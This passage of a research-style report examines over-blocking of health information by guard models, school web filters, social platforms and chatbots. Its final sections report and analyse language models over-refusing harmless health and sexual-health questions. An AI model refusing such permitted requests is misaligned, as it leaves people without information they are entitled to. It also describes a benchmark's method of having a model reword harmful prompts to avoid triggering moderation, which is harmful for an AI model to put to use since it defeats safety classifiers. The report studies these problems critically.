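Several newer models aim to make this approach faster. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that receives a text and a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the text promotes violence. The model's score is its probability for "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". Shieldstral had an F1 score of 0.913 on its developers' test of how well models adapt to new categories. The categories in that test differ by type of harm, such as physical violence and kidnapping, so the result doesn't show that the model can tell health advice from erotica on the same subject.

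PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, is smaller still. According to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, it reads a policy and returns scores from 0 to 1 for several categories in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live chat. It could return separate scores for explicitness and health instruction.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) stores policies in an editable tree. The model uses information from the caller to select a policy, then classifies the text under it. It chose the right place in the tree for 93% of test cases and the right safety label for 94%, and the whole process took about a quarter of a second. A tree could hold one clause for a primary school and another for an adult forum, but the caller would have to supply the facts needed to choose between them.

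Accuracy can vary widely with the policies and test cases. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents models that judge the behaviour of AI agents under rules the user writes. The 4-billion-parameter version was right 89% of the time on one benchmark and 72% on another. A vendor's overall accuracy figure is therefore a weak guide to how well a model will apply a new clause about sexual health.

### Paired examples

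Whichever kind of model a developer chooses, examples help show where the boundary is. The most useful examples are pairs that differ only in the feature that matters.

Shieldstral's developers built many pairs by changing the question. They had a language model rewrite a harmless text so that it fell into one category of harm, then asked about that category and a closely related one. The text was the same, but the right answer was "yes" for the first category and "no" for the second, which teaches a model to pay attention to the rule. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training data with a similar aim, in which a change to the active policy can change the correct label.

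A purpose exception also needs pairs in which the rule stays the same and the text changes. Here are four invented examples for the sample clause:

| | Allow | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Hold the condom at its base and withdraw while the penis is erect." | "He held the condom at its base and withdrew, observing that his wife was still aroused." |
| Slang | "Grab the bottom of the rubber and pull out while you're still hard." | "He grabbed the bottom of the rubber and pulled out, still hard, and his wife wanted more." |

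The training set needs examples from all four cells. If it had only formal advice and slangy stories, the model could label every example correctly by detecting slang, and would then block slangy advice. With all four, neither slang nor the word "condom" predicts the label, so the model has to distinguish instruction from narration.

The pair for a text-only classifier should never be two identical copies of the condom passage with different labels, because training on both would only push the score towards the middle.

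### Written rules against examples

Examples can also go into the prompt of a general language model, with or without written rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 4,000 Bluesky posts. The models received any images in the posts as well as the text, so the results are only indirect evidence about text-only classifiers.

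On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with examples of past decisions. Only about 27 of those posts broke Bluesky's rules, so the difference amounts to roughly one post. But using examples made the open model Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and roughly tripled the cost of running the commercial models. This was partly because the examples included images, so the gap would probably be smaller for text.

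When the models had only a short definition of each label, they flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules, including specific exceptions, roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and improved F1 scores by up to 25%. The added rules also clarified what each label covered, so the exceptions may account for only part of the gain.

The models did best when the prompt's examples were typical of each kind of violation, and much worse when they were the past violations most similar to the post under review. With the similar examples, the models flagged too many posts, particularly as rude. The safe examples in those prompts came from organisations' accounts, and the researchers didn't select them for similarity to the post. A classifier might likewise wrongly flag a condom leaflet if its prompt included the most similar pornography. Adding similar permitted texts might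 fix this, but the study didn't try it.

Models given identical rules can still disagree about whether an exception applies. When Gemma 4 labelled a post as rude and another open model, Qwen 3.5, labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on which model had made the better decision in only 40% of them. The "Order" paragraph in the sample clause might prevent some of these disagreements because it states that the exception takes precedence, but it wouldn't help when readers disagree about whether the text meets the conditions.

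Majumdar and colleagues also tested Shieldstral with Bluesky's policy. It flagged 34% of the random posts, while people judged 2.7% unsafe. A general model from the same developer, Mistral, flagged about 10%. Shieldstral may have done poorly because its training used short questions, while Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long. A developer using Shieldstral for the sample clause should probably turn each condition into a separate question.

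### Weighing a harmless and a harmful reading

Some guard models reason before they answer, but a model that settles on one interpretation early may simply find reasons to support it. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guard model, ARBITER, to write the strongest case that a user's prompt is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, each in at most 24 tokens. The model then compares the two cases in up to 40 tokens, chooses one and gives its label. If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the words in the prompt that led to the decision.

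The method resembles how a careful reader would compare two readings of a request for condom instructions. The harmless reading is that the user wants to prevent an infection, and the harmful one might be that the user wants erotica. Because the prompt is so short and ARBITER has no facts about the user, the comparison may depend mainly on which reading is more common.

Islam and colleagues trained versions of ARBITER on three datasets and tested each version on all three, which gave nine comparisons. In eight of them, models given ordinary training to consider two readings had lower F1 scores than models without reasoning. Most of the words in each training example belonged to the reasoning, so ordinary training gave little weight to getting the final label right. When the researchers scored the reasoning, label and explanation separately during training, ARBITER beat the model without reasoning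 in eight of the nine comparisons.

The second reading contributed less than those results suggest. When the researchers used the new training method on a model with a single line of reasoning, ARBITER outperformed that model in seven of the nine comparisons, but usually by no more than about 1.5 points out of 100. ARBITER takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a model that doesn't reason.

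One version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that contain alarming words. It wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, which it hadn't trained on, while the version trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged 13%. Considering a harmless reading evidently doesn't prevent over-blocking when a new dataset has a different standard for what counts as harmful.

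### How the exception fails

If the exception is too easy to satisfy, the classifier will miss restricted texts that contain some health vocabulary or a disclaimer. A developer can check for this by adding "This is health education" or a sentence about infections to Example B and seeing whether the answer changes. A fall in false positives is not enough to show that a new clause works, because the classifier may also be missing more restricted text, as GPT-4 did in the use and mention study.

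Keywords can also override the exception. False positives then cluster in the health texts with the most explicit words, even when those texts clearly give instructions. To test this, the developer can replace "erect penis" with a milder phrase and keep the rest of the instruction the same. If the answer changes from "restrict" to "allow", the original phrase was probably deciding the result. An ARBITER evidence list containing only anatomical terms would suggest the same problem.

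To reduce keyword errors, Yin and colleagues added harmless prompts with risky words to BingoGuard's training data, such as a sentence about a programmer who "killed the hanging process". XSTest contains similar cases. Many of these are easier than health advice because the alarming word is used in a harmless sense. In the condom passage, "penis" means the same thing as it does in pornography, so a good result on XSTest doesn't show that the classifier will allow the leaflet.

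A third failure is an exception that protects only formal English. The classifier allows a clinic's leaflet but blocks the same advice in slang, a dialect or another language. The sample clause forbids this, but the classifier may still make this error, especially if most of the health advice in its training data came from official sources. The developer can rewrite each exempt text in several styles and languages, have fluent speakers check that the advice is unchanged, and compare the false-positive rates across styles and languages.

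Vendors' figures may not show how well a classifier applies an exception across languages and dialects. Yin and colleagues say they didn't build BingoGuard for diverse languages or dialects. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with general knowledge questions instead of policies. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that this test doesn't directly measure classification. Still, a model that is worse at answering questions in Yoruba will probably also be worse at distinguishing advice from a story in that language. OpenAI's guide recommends sending cases that depend on regional or language differences to human review, which helps only if the reviewer can read the language.

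## Health information blocked by web filters and social platforms

A web filter or platform can hide a clinic's condom leaflet for three reasons. Its classifier may misclassify the text, for instance by mistaking the instructions for erotica. The classifier may classify the text correctly and apply a written rule that forbids it, as when a school blocks sex education. Or the filter or platform may block the whole site because of something on another page. Only misclassification is a failure to recognise purpose. If a school has decided to block sex education, a classifier that recognised sex education more reliably would block more of it.

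The choice of rule also affects what counts as over-blocking. If a school forbids sex education, hiding a sex education leaflet is consistent with the school's own rule but may be over-blocking under the law that required the filter. Studies apply different rules, so their percentages are hard to compare.

### The 2002 study of filter settings

*Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, is the most useful measurement and one of the oldest. It was published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2002 and funded by the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health charity. The study simulated how teenagers search for health information. According to a summary on the health website EmpowHER, the researchers first watched 12 teenagers carry out 69 searches. They then ran 24 health searches and six pornography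 searches on six search engines, which produced 3,987 web addresses.

The researchers themselves classified 2,467 sites as health information, 516 as pornography and 1,004 as neither, then tested seven filters on them. The loosest setting blocked only the pornography category. The moderate setting added a few others, such as illicit drugs and weapons. The strictest blocked every category a school or library might conceivably want blocked, and left open only a few, including news, education and health.

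| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Strictest | 24% | 91% |

Averaged across the filters, moving from the loosest to the strictest setting would block about 21 more of the 516 pornographic sites and about 560 more of the 2,467 health sites, or about 27 health sites for each pornographic one. The step from moderate to strictest accounts for roughly 470 of those health sites but only about five of the pornographic ones. The ratios would change with a different mix of sites, but the percentages of each type blocked show the same pattern.

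The strict setting blocked more categories rather than lowering a threshold. The health category was never blocked, so a filter that blocked a health site must have put it in another category, either as well or instead. Some of those labels were probably wrong. Others may have been accurate, in which case the site was blocked because the administrator had chosen to block far more than pornography.

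Filters also blocked the sites most like the condom leaflet more often than the averages suggest. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reports that even the loosest setting blocked about one in ten of the non-pornographic results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". The moderate setting blocked 20% to 27%, depending on the term. Women's eNews' *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* reports that the strictest setting blocked 50% of sexual health results. The blocked pages included US government pages on sexually transmitted diseases and birth control failure rates.

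The researchers counted any site with both health information and pornography as pornography, so a hard case, such as a site that mixed condom advice with erotica, couldn't add to the errors on health sites. The filters also blocked different sites. At the strictest setting, 63% of the health sites were blocked by at least one filter, but the average filter blocked only 24%. A pupil who couldn't open a page at school might have been able to open it at the library. The study didn't check whether blocked information was available on other sites, so it can't show how many teenagers failed to find an answer.

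David Burt of N2H2, a company with 40% of the school-filter market, told Women's eNews that the filters blocked pornography effectively and "block a little of what they're not supposed to block". That is a fair description of the loosest setting. The Kaiser Family Foundation's summary, *See No Evil* (2002), reached a similar conclusion, except at the most restrictive settings. That exception mattered because many schools, libraries and parents used the most restrictive level, according to InternetNews' *Study*.

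### School filters since 2003

In a much larger test, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2003) searched for topics from the school curriculums of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina, and checked 973,215 of the resulting pages against two filters. N2H2's filter, Bess, blocked 31,549 pages, or 3.24%. SurfControl blocked 3,522, or 0.36%, in a configuration that the researchers thought was typical of schools.

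EFF concluded that between 97% and 99% of the blocks were wrong. Its researchers examined 294 of the pages that Bess blocked and 324 of those that SurfControl blocked, and asked whether an American court would find that the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) required each block. This federal law, passed in 2000, makes schools filter obscene or harmful images if they want subsidised internet access.

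The figure is the share of blocked pages that were blocked by mistake. Searches for school topics turn up very little pornography, so a filter that makes occasional mistakes will be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. Almost all of the 973,215 pages were permissible under CIPA, so the false-positive rate, which is the share of permissible pages that were blocked, was only about 3% for Bess and less than 0.4% for SurfControl.

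The test also counted a block on a pornographic story without pictures as an error, because CIPA covers only images. Allowing for such stories lowered the share of wrong blocks only slightly, to 98% for Bess and 95% for SurfControl. But schools may block more than CIPA requires, and SurfControl's usual settings for schools included chat and gambling. Many of the blocks counted as errors were on pages that a school had deliberately chosen to exclude.

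EFF's researchers also found that the filters had put between a third and a half of the blocked pages in the wrong category. SurfControl, for example, listed a guide to punctuation as sexually explicit, and the researchers wondered whether the word "period" was the cause. The other blocked pages seemed correctly labelled, so better classification would not have unblocked them.

A wrong label does not always cause a wrong block. The researchers examined 63 blocked pages from searches on "dating" and found that 15 were mislabelled. They thought only four of the 63 should have stayed open, because many of the 15 belonged in another blocked category.

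SurfControl blocked health topics more often than most others. It blocked 1.14% of the pages for California's health curriculum, about three times its overall rate, and 5.5% of those for a topic on students' developing sexuality. Its "Sex Education" category was switched on, so at least some of these blocks followed from the settings. Bess blocked 3.35% of the Californian health pages, close to its overall rate, but it blocked 42% of the results for a lesson on keeping hands clean, perhaps because the search had found pages about the Alanis Morissette song "Hands Clean".

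For *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024), The Markup requested web filter records from 26 school districts and received them from 16. Of the 13 districts that gave the categories behind the blocks, eight blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine blocked sites in a general health category. The journalists had started with the 15 districts that banned the most books, so the results don't represent American schools as a whole.

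The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) reports more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. That number includes advertisements and other parts of pages that a pupil might not notice, and nobody judged a random sample of the blocks. The records also can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because they don't show how many permitted health pages the filters let through. Some of the blocks applied only to guests on the network, which is how two districts explained blocks on sites such as cdc.gov, the federal public health agency's website.

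In most of the clear cases in the records, the written rule caused the blocking. The Rockwood district in Missouri blocked almost 50 sites that its filter labelled "human sexuality". They included advocacy and support sites, and none hosted pornographic images. The filter had apparently sorted them as its maker intended. The district's chief information officer, Bob Deneau, said that staff considered whether a category had an educational purpose before they unblocked it. This is a purpose exception, but people apply it category by category, and blocking is the default. Rockwood later unblocked The Trevor Project, a suicide prevention service for LGBTQ+ young people, for its high schools but not for younger pupils.

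Scott Hansen, the chief technology officer in Manatee County, Florida, told The Markup that the popular filters now categorise the web well. If he is right, miscategorised sites account for less of the blocking than they did in 2003. Manatee's records show that even teachers couldn't open sex education sites. Joshua Mukai of Securly, a filtering company, defended its separate category for sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy by saying that schools can use it to allow such sites for suitable age groups. Seattle's schools left that category open, but another district could use it to block all of those sites with one setting.

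Surveys suggest such blocks are common. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive’ Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports on a nationally representative survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. About half of the teachers said their schools blocked information about sexual orientation and reproductive health. About 70% of teachers and students said filters got in the way of assignments. These are shares of people, so a teacher whose school blocks one useful site may count the same as one whose school blocks hundreds.

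Some people who want stronger protection against pornography also complain about over-blocking. In *Parents' Survey*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Tutor (2025) warns that filters often miss obscene material yet can block information about medical treatment, drugs and relationships.

### Reproductive health on Meta's platforms

Schools can release logs from their web filters, but most of the evidence about platforms consists of complaints. In 2025 EFF asked people and organisations to send in examples of abortion-related posts that platforms had removed. EFF (2026) reports nearly 100 examples, and its staff concluded that almost none had broken the platform's stated rules.

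We can't calculate a removal rate from this collection, because people with a grievance were the most likely to respond and nobody knows how many similar posts stayed up. First Amendment Watch adds that it isn't clear whether removals are increasing or people are posting more. But the examples show that platforms sometimes removed material that their own rules allowed.

According to Pinsof (2025), health policy strategist Lauren Kahre explained in a post on Threads, Meta's text-based network, that abortion pills were available by mail and gave facts about their shelf life and storage. Meta removed the post under its rule against buying, selling or exchanging prescription drugs. Yet in February 2024 Meta had told Amnesty International that unpaid posts could educate users about medication abortion and give guidance on legal access to medicines.

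The post seems to have been misread. An explanation of how to get pills by mail uses the same drug names and much of the same vocabulary as an advertisement for them, but it doesn't offer to sell them. According to an EFF newsletter, Meta most often cited its rule on drug sales when it removed the abortion-related posts in the collection. By August 2026, EFF was arguing that Meta's systems routinely fail to tell drug sales from health information. The examples support the claim that this happens, but they can't show how often.

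Meta's assurance to Amnesty covered only unpaid posts. A women's health company that pays to promote the same text must also meet Meta's advertising rules. If Meta rejects the advertisement, a stricter advertising rule may be the cause, so one would have to compare the text with that rule before blaming the classifier.

A single word can also cause a classifier to misread a post. In *CDT & ACLU Urge Meta Oversight Board to Protect Speech*, Mathias describes the two civil liberties groups' comments on three abortion-related posts. The groups asked Meta to refine its hostile speech classifier so that it wouldn't remove political posts that used the word "kill" without inciting violence.

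A 2026 case is better documented. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* describes an Instagram video, posted in February, about the side effects of several prescription drugs for nausea in pregnancy. The woman who posted it also said she had received fentanyl, a powerful opioid, as part of her medical care during labour. An automated system detected the post, and Meta removed it after several human reviews. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case in July.

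Meta's *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* explains that the company removed a post under a ban on admitting to personal use of high-risk drugs, including fentanyl. Meta also gave the account a strike and temporarily limited its features. When the Board raised the case, Meta accepted that the removal was an error and restored the post. The Board published its decision later, on 29 October 2026.

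A text-only classifier could have avoided this misreading, as long as it received the woman's statement that the fentanyl was part of her care. But human reviewers made the same mistake, and others upheld the decision after she appealed. When both software and people misread a post like this, the rule or the guidance on applying it may be part of the problem.

The correct decision would still have restricted the video. Meta's rule allows people to say that they have used prescription drugs, but it hides such posts from anyone under 18 and doesn't recommend them to other users. Under this rule, a pregnant seventeen-year-old couldn't have seen the video even if every reviewer had understood it.

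CensHERship, a British campaign, also commented on the case, reporting that 95% of the women's health organisations and individuals it surveyed had experienced removals or restrictions on social media (Oversight Board, *Prescription drugs in pregnancy and childbirth*, 2026). This is again a percentage of people and organisations, not of posts. If each post had an independent 1% chance of removal, about 95% of organisations that published 300 posts would lose at least one. The survey result could therefore be accurate even if platforms removed only 1% of posts.

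Counts of removed posts also miss the posts that people decide not to write. *Developing a Trauma-Informed Social Media Campaign* (Marshall, Dhillon and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign about endometriosis, a disease that causes severe pelvic pain. The researchers kept to "positive" language and experiences because of Meta's algorithm, and acknowledged that this could give a one-sided picture of the disease. The campaign recorded 8.5 million impressions on Instagram and Pinterest in March 2025. It would look like a success if judged by the number of posts removed, although it left out some of what patients wanted to say.

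Academic reviews haven't supplied the missing figures. In *Impacts of Sexual and Reproductive Health and Rights Misinformation in Digital Spaces*, Purnat, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) examined 254 studies and other documents and concluded that moderation policies restrict credible information while misinformation spreads. But they had searched for work on misinformation, and only 27 of the documents were quantitative studies. They identified a recurring complaint but didn't measure how much accurate information platforms remove.

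### Drug advice that the rule forbids

Harm reduction gives people who use drugs practical ways to lower the risks, such as testing a pill before taking it. In *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, Gomes and Sultan (2024) argue that platforms often treat this advice as promotion of drugs. They compare written policies and collect examples, but have no sample from which to calculate how often this happens. Gomes works for Release, a British drugs charity whose Instagram account is one of the examples.

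Some of the removals look like errors. In 2018 Facebook deleted Sesh Safety, a group where 50,000 people mainly shared safety advice. The group had its own process for removing offers to buy or sell drugs. Facebook declined to say why it deleted the group. Platforms also removed posts by The Loop, which is officially accredited in Britain to test drugs and publish safety messages. A text-only classifier would have no information about that accreditation unless it appeared in the post.

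In other cases, the written rule itself allows little of the advice. When Gomes and Sultan compared the policies, Meta banned posts in which people admitted to using drugs without acknowledging help to stop. Suppose somebody writes, "I test my pills first, and I never take them alone." The purpose is clear from the words, but even a classifier that identified it correctly would have to flag the post, because it admits to drug use and doesn't mention help to stop.

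TikTok's policy allowed recovery stories and arguments about changing drug laws but banned posts that showed people using drugs. It didn't make clear whether advice on safer drug use was allowed. Gomes and Sultan point out that a cautious moderator could read such rules as banning harm reduction content even where they don't explicitly forbid it. To fix this, a platform would have to write an exception for harm reduction into the rule. Retraining the classifier on the existing rule could make it remove more harm reduction advice.

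Very little text can set off a restriction. After the charity Release added the word "drugs" to its account title, Instagram flagged three older posts and stopped recommending the account. Gomes and Sultan think the new word triggered an automatic review. Instagram didn't remove the account, but people who weren't already following it became less likely to find its advice.

### Whole sites, accounts and forums

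Filters sometimes block a page because of its web host, regardless of its content. In EFF's 2003 test, Bess blocked a page about a school's community partners because the school used Tripod, a free web host. The page's label, "Free Pages", was accurate but unrelated to its content.

Schools still block entire large sites. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools leaves teachers in the lurch too* (2024) describes a teacher whose district blocked archive.org, a library of books and saved web pages. In California, a Spanish teacher had to abandon a lesson because the school's filter blocked every link to the broadcaster Telemundo. Classifying passages more accurately wouldn't have helped in either case, because the filters blocked whole sites.

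About a quarter of the reports that EFF collected in 2025 concerned whole accounts or pages that a platform had disabled. Lesser penalties can also affect more than the offending post. Thomas (2025) describes the Miscarriage and Abortion Hotline, which was already receiving 25 to 45 calls and texts a day in 2022. In March 2025 Instagram removed several of its posts and barred it from livestreaming and creating advertisements until late June. One misread post may therefore limit the reach of later posts that no classifier has flagged.

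The UK's *Online Safety Act* can encourage operators to restrict entire health forums. A forum for people recovering from eating disorders may contain posts that meet the Act's definition of harmful content, even when the people who wrote them want to help. An operator that can't judge every post may put the whole forum behind an age check. Teenagers would then lose access to the harmless recovery posts along with the risky ones.

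A forum about contraception has less reason to do this, since the Act's pornography duties don't cover written condom advice. The operator may still prefer a check on the whole forum because it is cheaper than sorting the posts.

### Meta's move to AI review

Meta is handing more of these decisions to AI. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in June that AI already did half of the company's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted this share to exceed 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

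In November, several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was causing errors, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Layoffs had also left fewer people to correct the mistakes. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

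Meta replied that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal. The employees didn't give the Guardian an error rate to compare with these figures, and their complaints weren't specifically about health posts. The pregnancy case also shows that human reviewers can repeat a classifier's mistake.

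Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports one employee's concern that faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale. This could happen even if the AI is more accurate. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by 74%.

An average improvement can also hide worse results for health information. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts, 20 of them on health advice. An AI system that makes 870 mistakes on the same posts achieves Meta's 13% improvement, even if 80 of those mistakes are on health advice, four times as many as the reviewers made.

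## Health text refused or removed by language models and training-data filters

A chatbot may refuse to explain how to use a condom. Refusing a request that it should answer is called over-refusal, and it can leave the person who asked as uninformed as a school filter that blocks a clinic's leaflet would. Filtering training data can also leave a model with less information about a health topic. Researchers have measured both problems, but the refusal rates they report range from almost zero to more than 80%.

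### Two tests with very different refusal rates

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on health prompts that were meant to be harmless but likely to trigger refusals. They reported separate results for the hardest thousand of the 31,920 prompts. *HealMed* (2026), which 23 physicians and other medical experts helped to build, used more ordinary medical questions and found refusal rates close to zero.

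| Model | Hardest 1,000 prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench | Open-ended questions in HealMed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | – |
| o4-mini | 60.3% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | – |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 0% |

OpenAI's o4-mini refused 603 of the 1,000 hard prompts but only one of 3,600 questions in HealMed, so the use of newer models can't explain the gap in refusal rates between the two tests.

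Some of the gap may come from how the researchers counted refusals. HealMed's team counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. Zhang and colleagues searched the Health-ORSC-Bench replies for keywords that signal a refusal. A reply such as "I can't recommend a dose, but here is how doctors choose one" could count as a refusal in Health-ORSC-Bench but not in HealMed.

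HealMed included 400 questions in each of nine languages, 3,600 in total. None of the four models whose refusals were counted refused a question in English. GPT-5.4 refused one in Portuguese and one in Japanese. The older GPT-4o refused 16, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu, so a low refusal rate in English doesn't guarantee a low rate in other languages.

Most of the gap probably comes from the prompts themselves.

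### How the researchers made the hard prompts

Zhang and colleagues started with 2,306 harmful health prompts from seven existing datasets. GPT-5 sorted them into seven categories: self-harm, drug abuse, false medical claims, advice that should come from a professional, breaches of health privacy, psychological manipulation ("mental abuse") and biological or chemical harm. Kimi K2, a model with few safety restrictions, then rewrote them as 39,886 supposedly harmless prompts.

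The rewriting instructions make it doubtful that all the results were harmless. They required Kimi K2 to "retain the original prompt intention" while avoiding any language that could trigger a moderation system, to leave out words about harm, risk or safety, and to use metaphor if the original was too sensitive. A model that followed these instructions could disguise a harmful request without making it harmless.

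Seven guard models then checked the rewritten prompts, and the researchers kept each prompt that at least four models classified as not harmful. A prompt could therefore stay in the benchmark even if three models classified it as harmful. One of the seven, ShieldGemma 2, is a model for moderating images. The vote is also weak evidence that the prompts were harmless because Kimi K2 had instructions to avoid the language that such models are designed to detect. Sixteen people helped check the data, but they only sorted a sample of the original harmful prompts into categories and didn't judge whether the rewritten ones were harmless.

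One of the paper's examples is a request for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy is the magnified examination of skin, and melanocytic growths include moles and melanoma. The phrase seems to mean making skin images support a false finding. Fifteen models refused the request, and the benchmark counts each refusal as an error.

Other refusals look like mistakes. Twenty-one models refused to explain how a breathing specialist's claims might change the public's understanding of climate and breathing. GPT-5 answered with an analysis of the specialist's rhetoric, which seems a reasonable reading of the question. Grok-4, which Zhang and colleagues used to judge the replies, also sorted the prompts by intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. The paper reports results for all three groups, so Grok-4 did not label every prompt benign.

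The definition of "hard" raises the refusal rates further. A prompt qualified if at least ten of the 30 models refused it, and the researchers reported how often the same 30 models refused the qualifying prompts. So the average had to be at least a third, however permissive the models were in general, and it was about 42%. These rates don't apply even to the rest of the benchmark, let alone to the questions people normally ask.

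Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on o4-mini and receives 10,000 questions, of which ten resemble the hard prompts. At the rates in the table, it would refuse about six of those ten and three of the other 9,990. The overall refusal rate would be 0.09%, but someone who asked one of the ten would probably get no answer. Neither benchmark measures how common such questions are, so we can't use them to calculate a refusal rate for real users.

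The hard prompts are more useful for comparing models, but the results depend heavily on the topic. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 83% of the prompts about biological or chemical harm, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 21%. On mental abuse, Claude refused 38% and Gemini 62%. A developer who chose a model by its overall score could therefore pick the one that refuses more often on the topic that matters most to their users.

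### What the models did when they didn't refuse

A low refusal rate can reflect poor judgement, since a model that answered everything would never over-refuse. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the models the harmful originals as well. OpenAI's newest models in the test refused the largest number of harmful prompts, but also most of the supposedly harmless ones. Qwen3-Next, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Max refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but they refused fewer harmful ones than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models did. Most of the specialised medical models refused few prompts of either kind.

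The researchers also measured safe completion, in which a model helps as far as is safe and leaves out the dangerous detail. Grok-4 rated each reply for safety and helpfulness. A safe reply counted as a safe completion if it answered at least part of the question or offered a concrete alternative.

Of the five models compared, Qwen-Max did best on the hard prompts, with a safe-completion rate of about 70% and a refusal rate of 0.1% by keyword search. Nearly 30% of its replies were unsafe or not much help. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 6.9% of the hard prompts, but its safe-completion rate was under 10%. A ranking by refusal rate alone would put Meditron far above GPT-5.

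According to the paper, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 also had high safe-completion rates. These are hard to reconcile with their refusal rates unless some replies counted as both. GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the hard prompts, so if its safe-completion rate was above about 33%, the keyword search must have counted some helpful replies as refusals. For someone asking about a medicine, a partial answer that starts with an apology may be much better than no answer.

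HealMed also shows why the refusal rate isn't enough, since a Zulu speaker who gets a confused answer may be no better off than one who gets a refusal. Across the ten models whose open-ended answers the researchers scored, 10% of the English answers got less than 3 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. The main problems were poor terminology and fluency. This was mostly a weakness of the open and medical models, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did well even in the languages with fewer resources.

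### Whether safer models must refuse more

The GPT and Qwen results suggest a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (2024), whose method Zhang and colleagues adapted for health, reports that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

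A more recent test of 72 models, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), found no such pattern. The models gave commands to a simulated health-care robot, and the correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%.

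Some newer models still refused harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both more than other Claude models. A robot can injure a patient directly, so these rates may not carry over to questions about health. HealMed doesn't show whether they do, because its refusal count left out the Claude models, although the team tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on other tasks. GPT-5.4's two refusals in 3,600 questions are good evidence of how it handles ordinary questions, but not of how other developers' models or later models would.

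### Questions about sexual health

Health-ORSC-Bench has no category for sexual health, and HealMed doesn't give a separate refusal rate for it. Most studies of how chatbots respond to sexual health questions are small, and many used models that are now old.

In 2023, Barlas and Tunç asked ChatGPT and Gemini 15 common questions about erectile dysfunction (*Quality of Chatbot Responses to the Most Popular Questions Regarding Erectile Dysfunction*, 2025). ChatGPT answered all of them, but Gemini said it couldn't answer two. Two non-answers out of 15 are compatible with a true non-answer rate of about 2% to 40%. The researchers didn't establish whether a safety rule caused the non-answers.

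A chatbot can decline to answer for reasons unrelated to safety. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* (Latt, Aung and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with two custom chatbots, all based on GPT-3.5, using 195 real questions from callers to a sexual health clinic in Melbourne. One custom chatbot could use only the clinic's website and Australian treatment guidelines, and it couldn't answer 24 of the 192 questions in the main analysis (12.5%). That rate is far above the refusal rates in HealMed, but it was caused by the deliberate limit on the chatbot's sources. Counting every non-answer as over-refusal would wrongly attribute these 24 to safety training.

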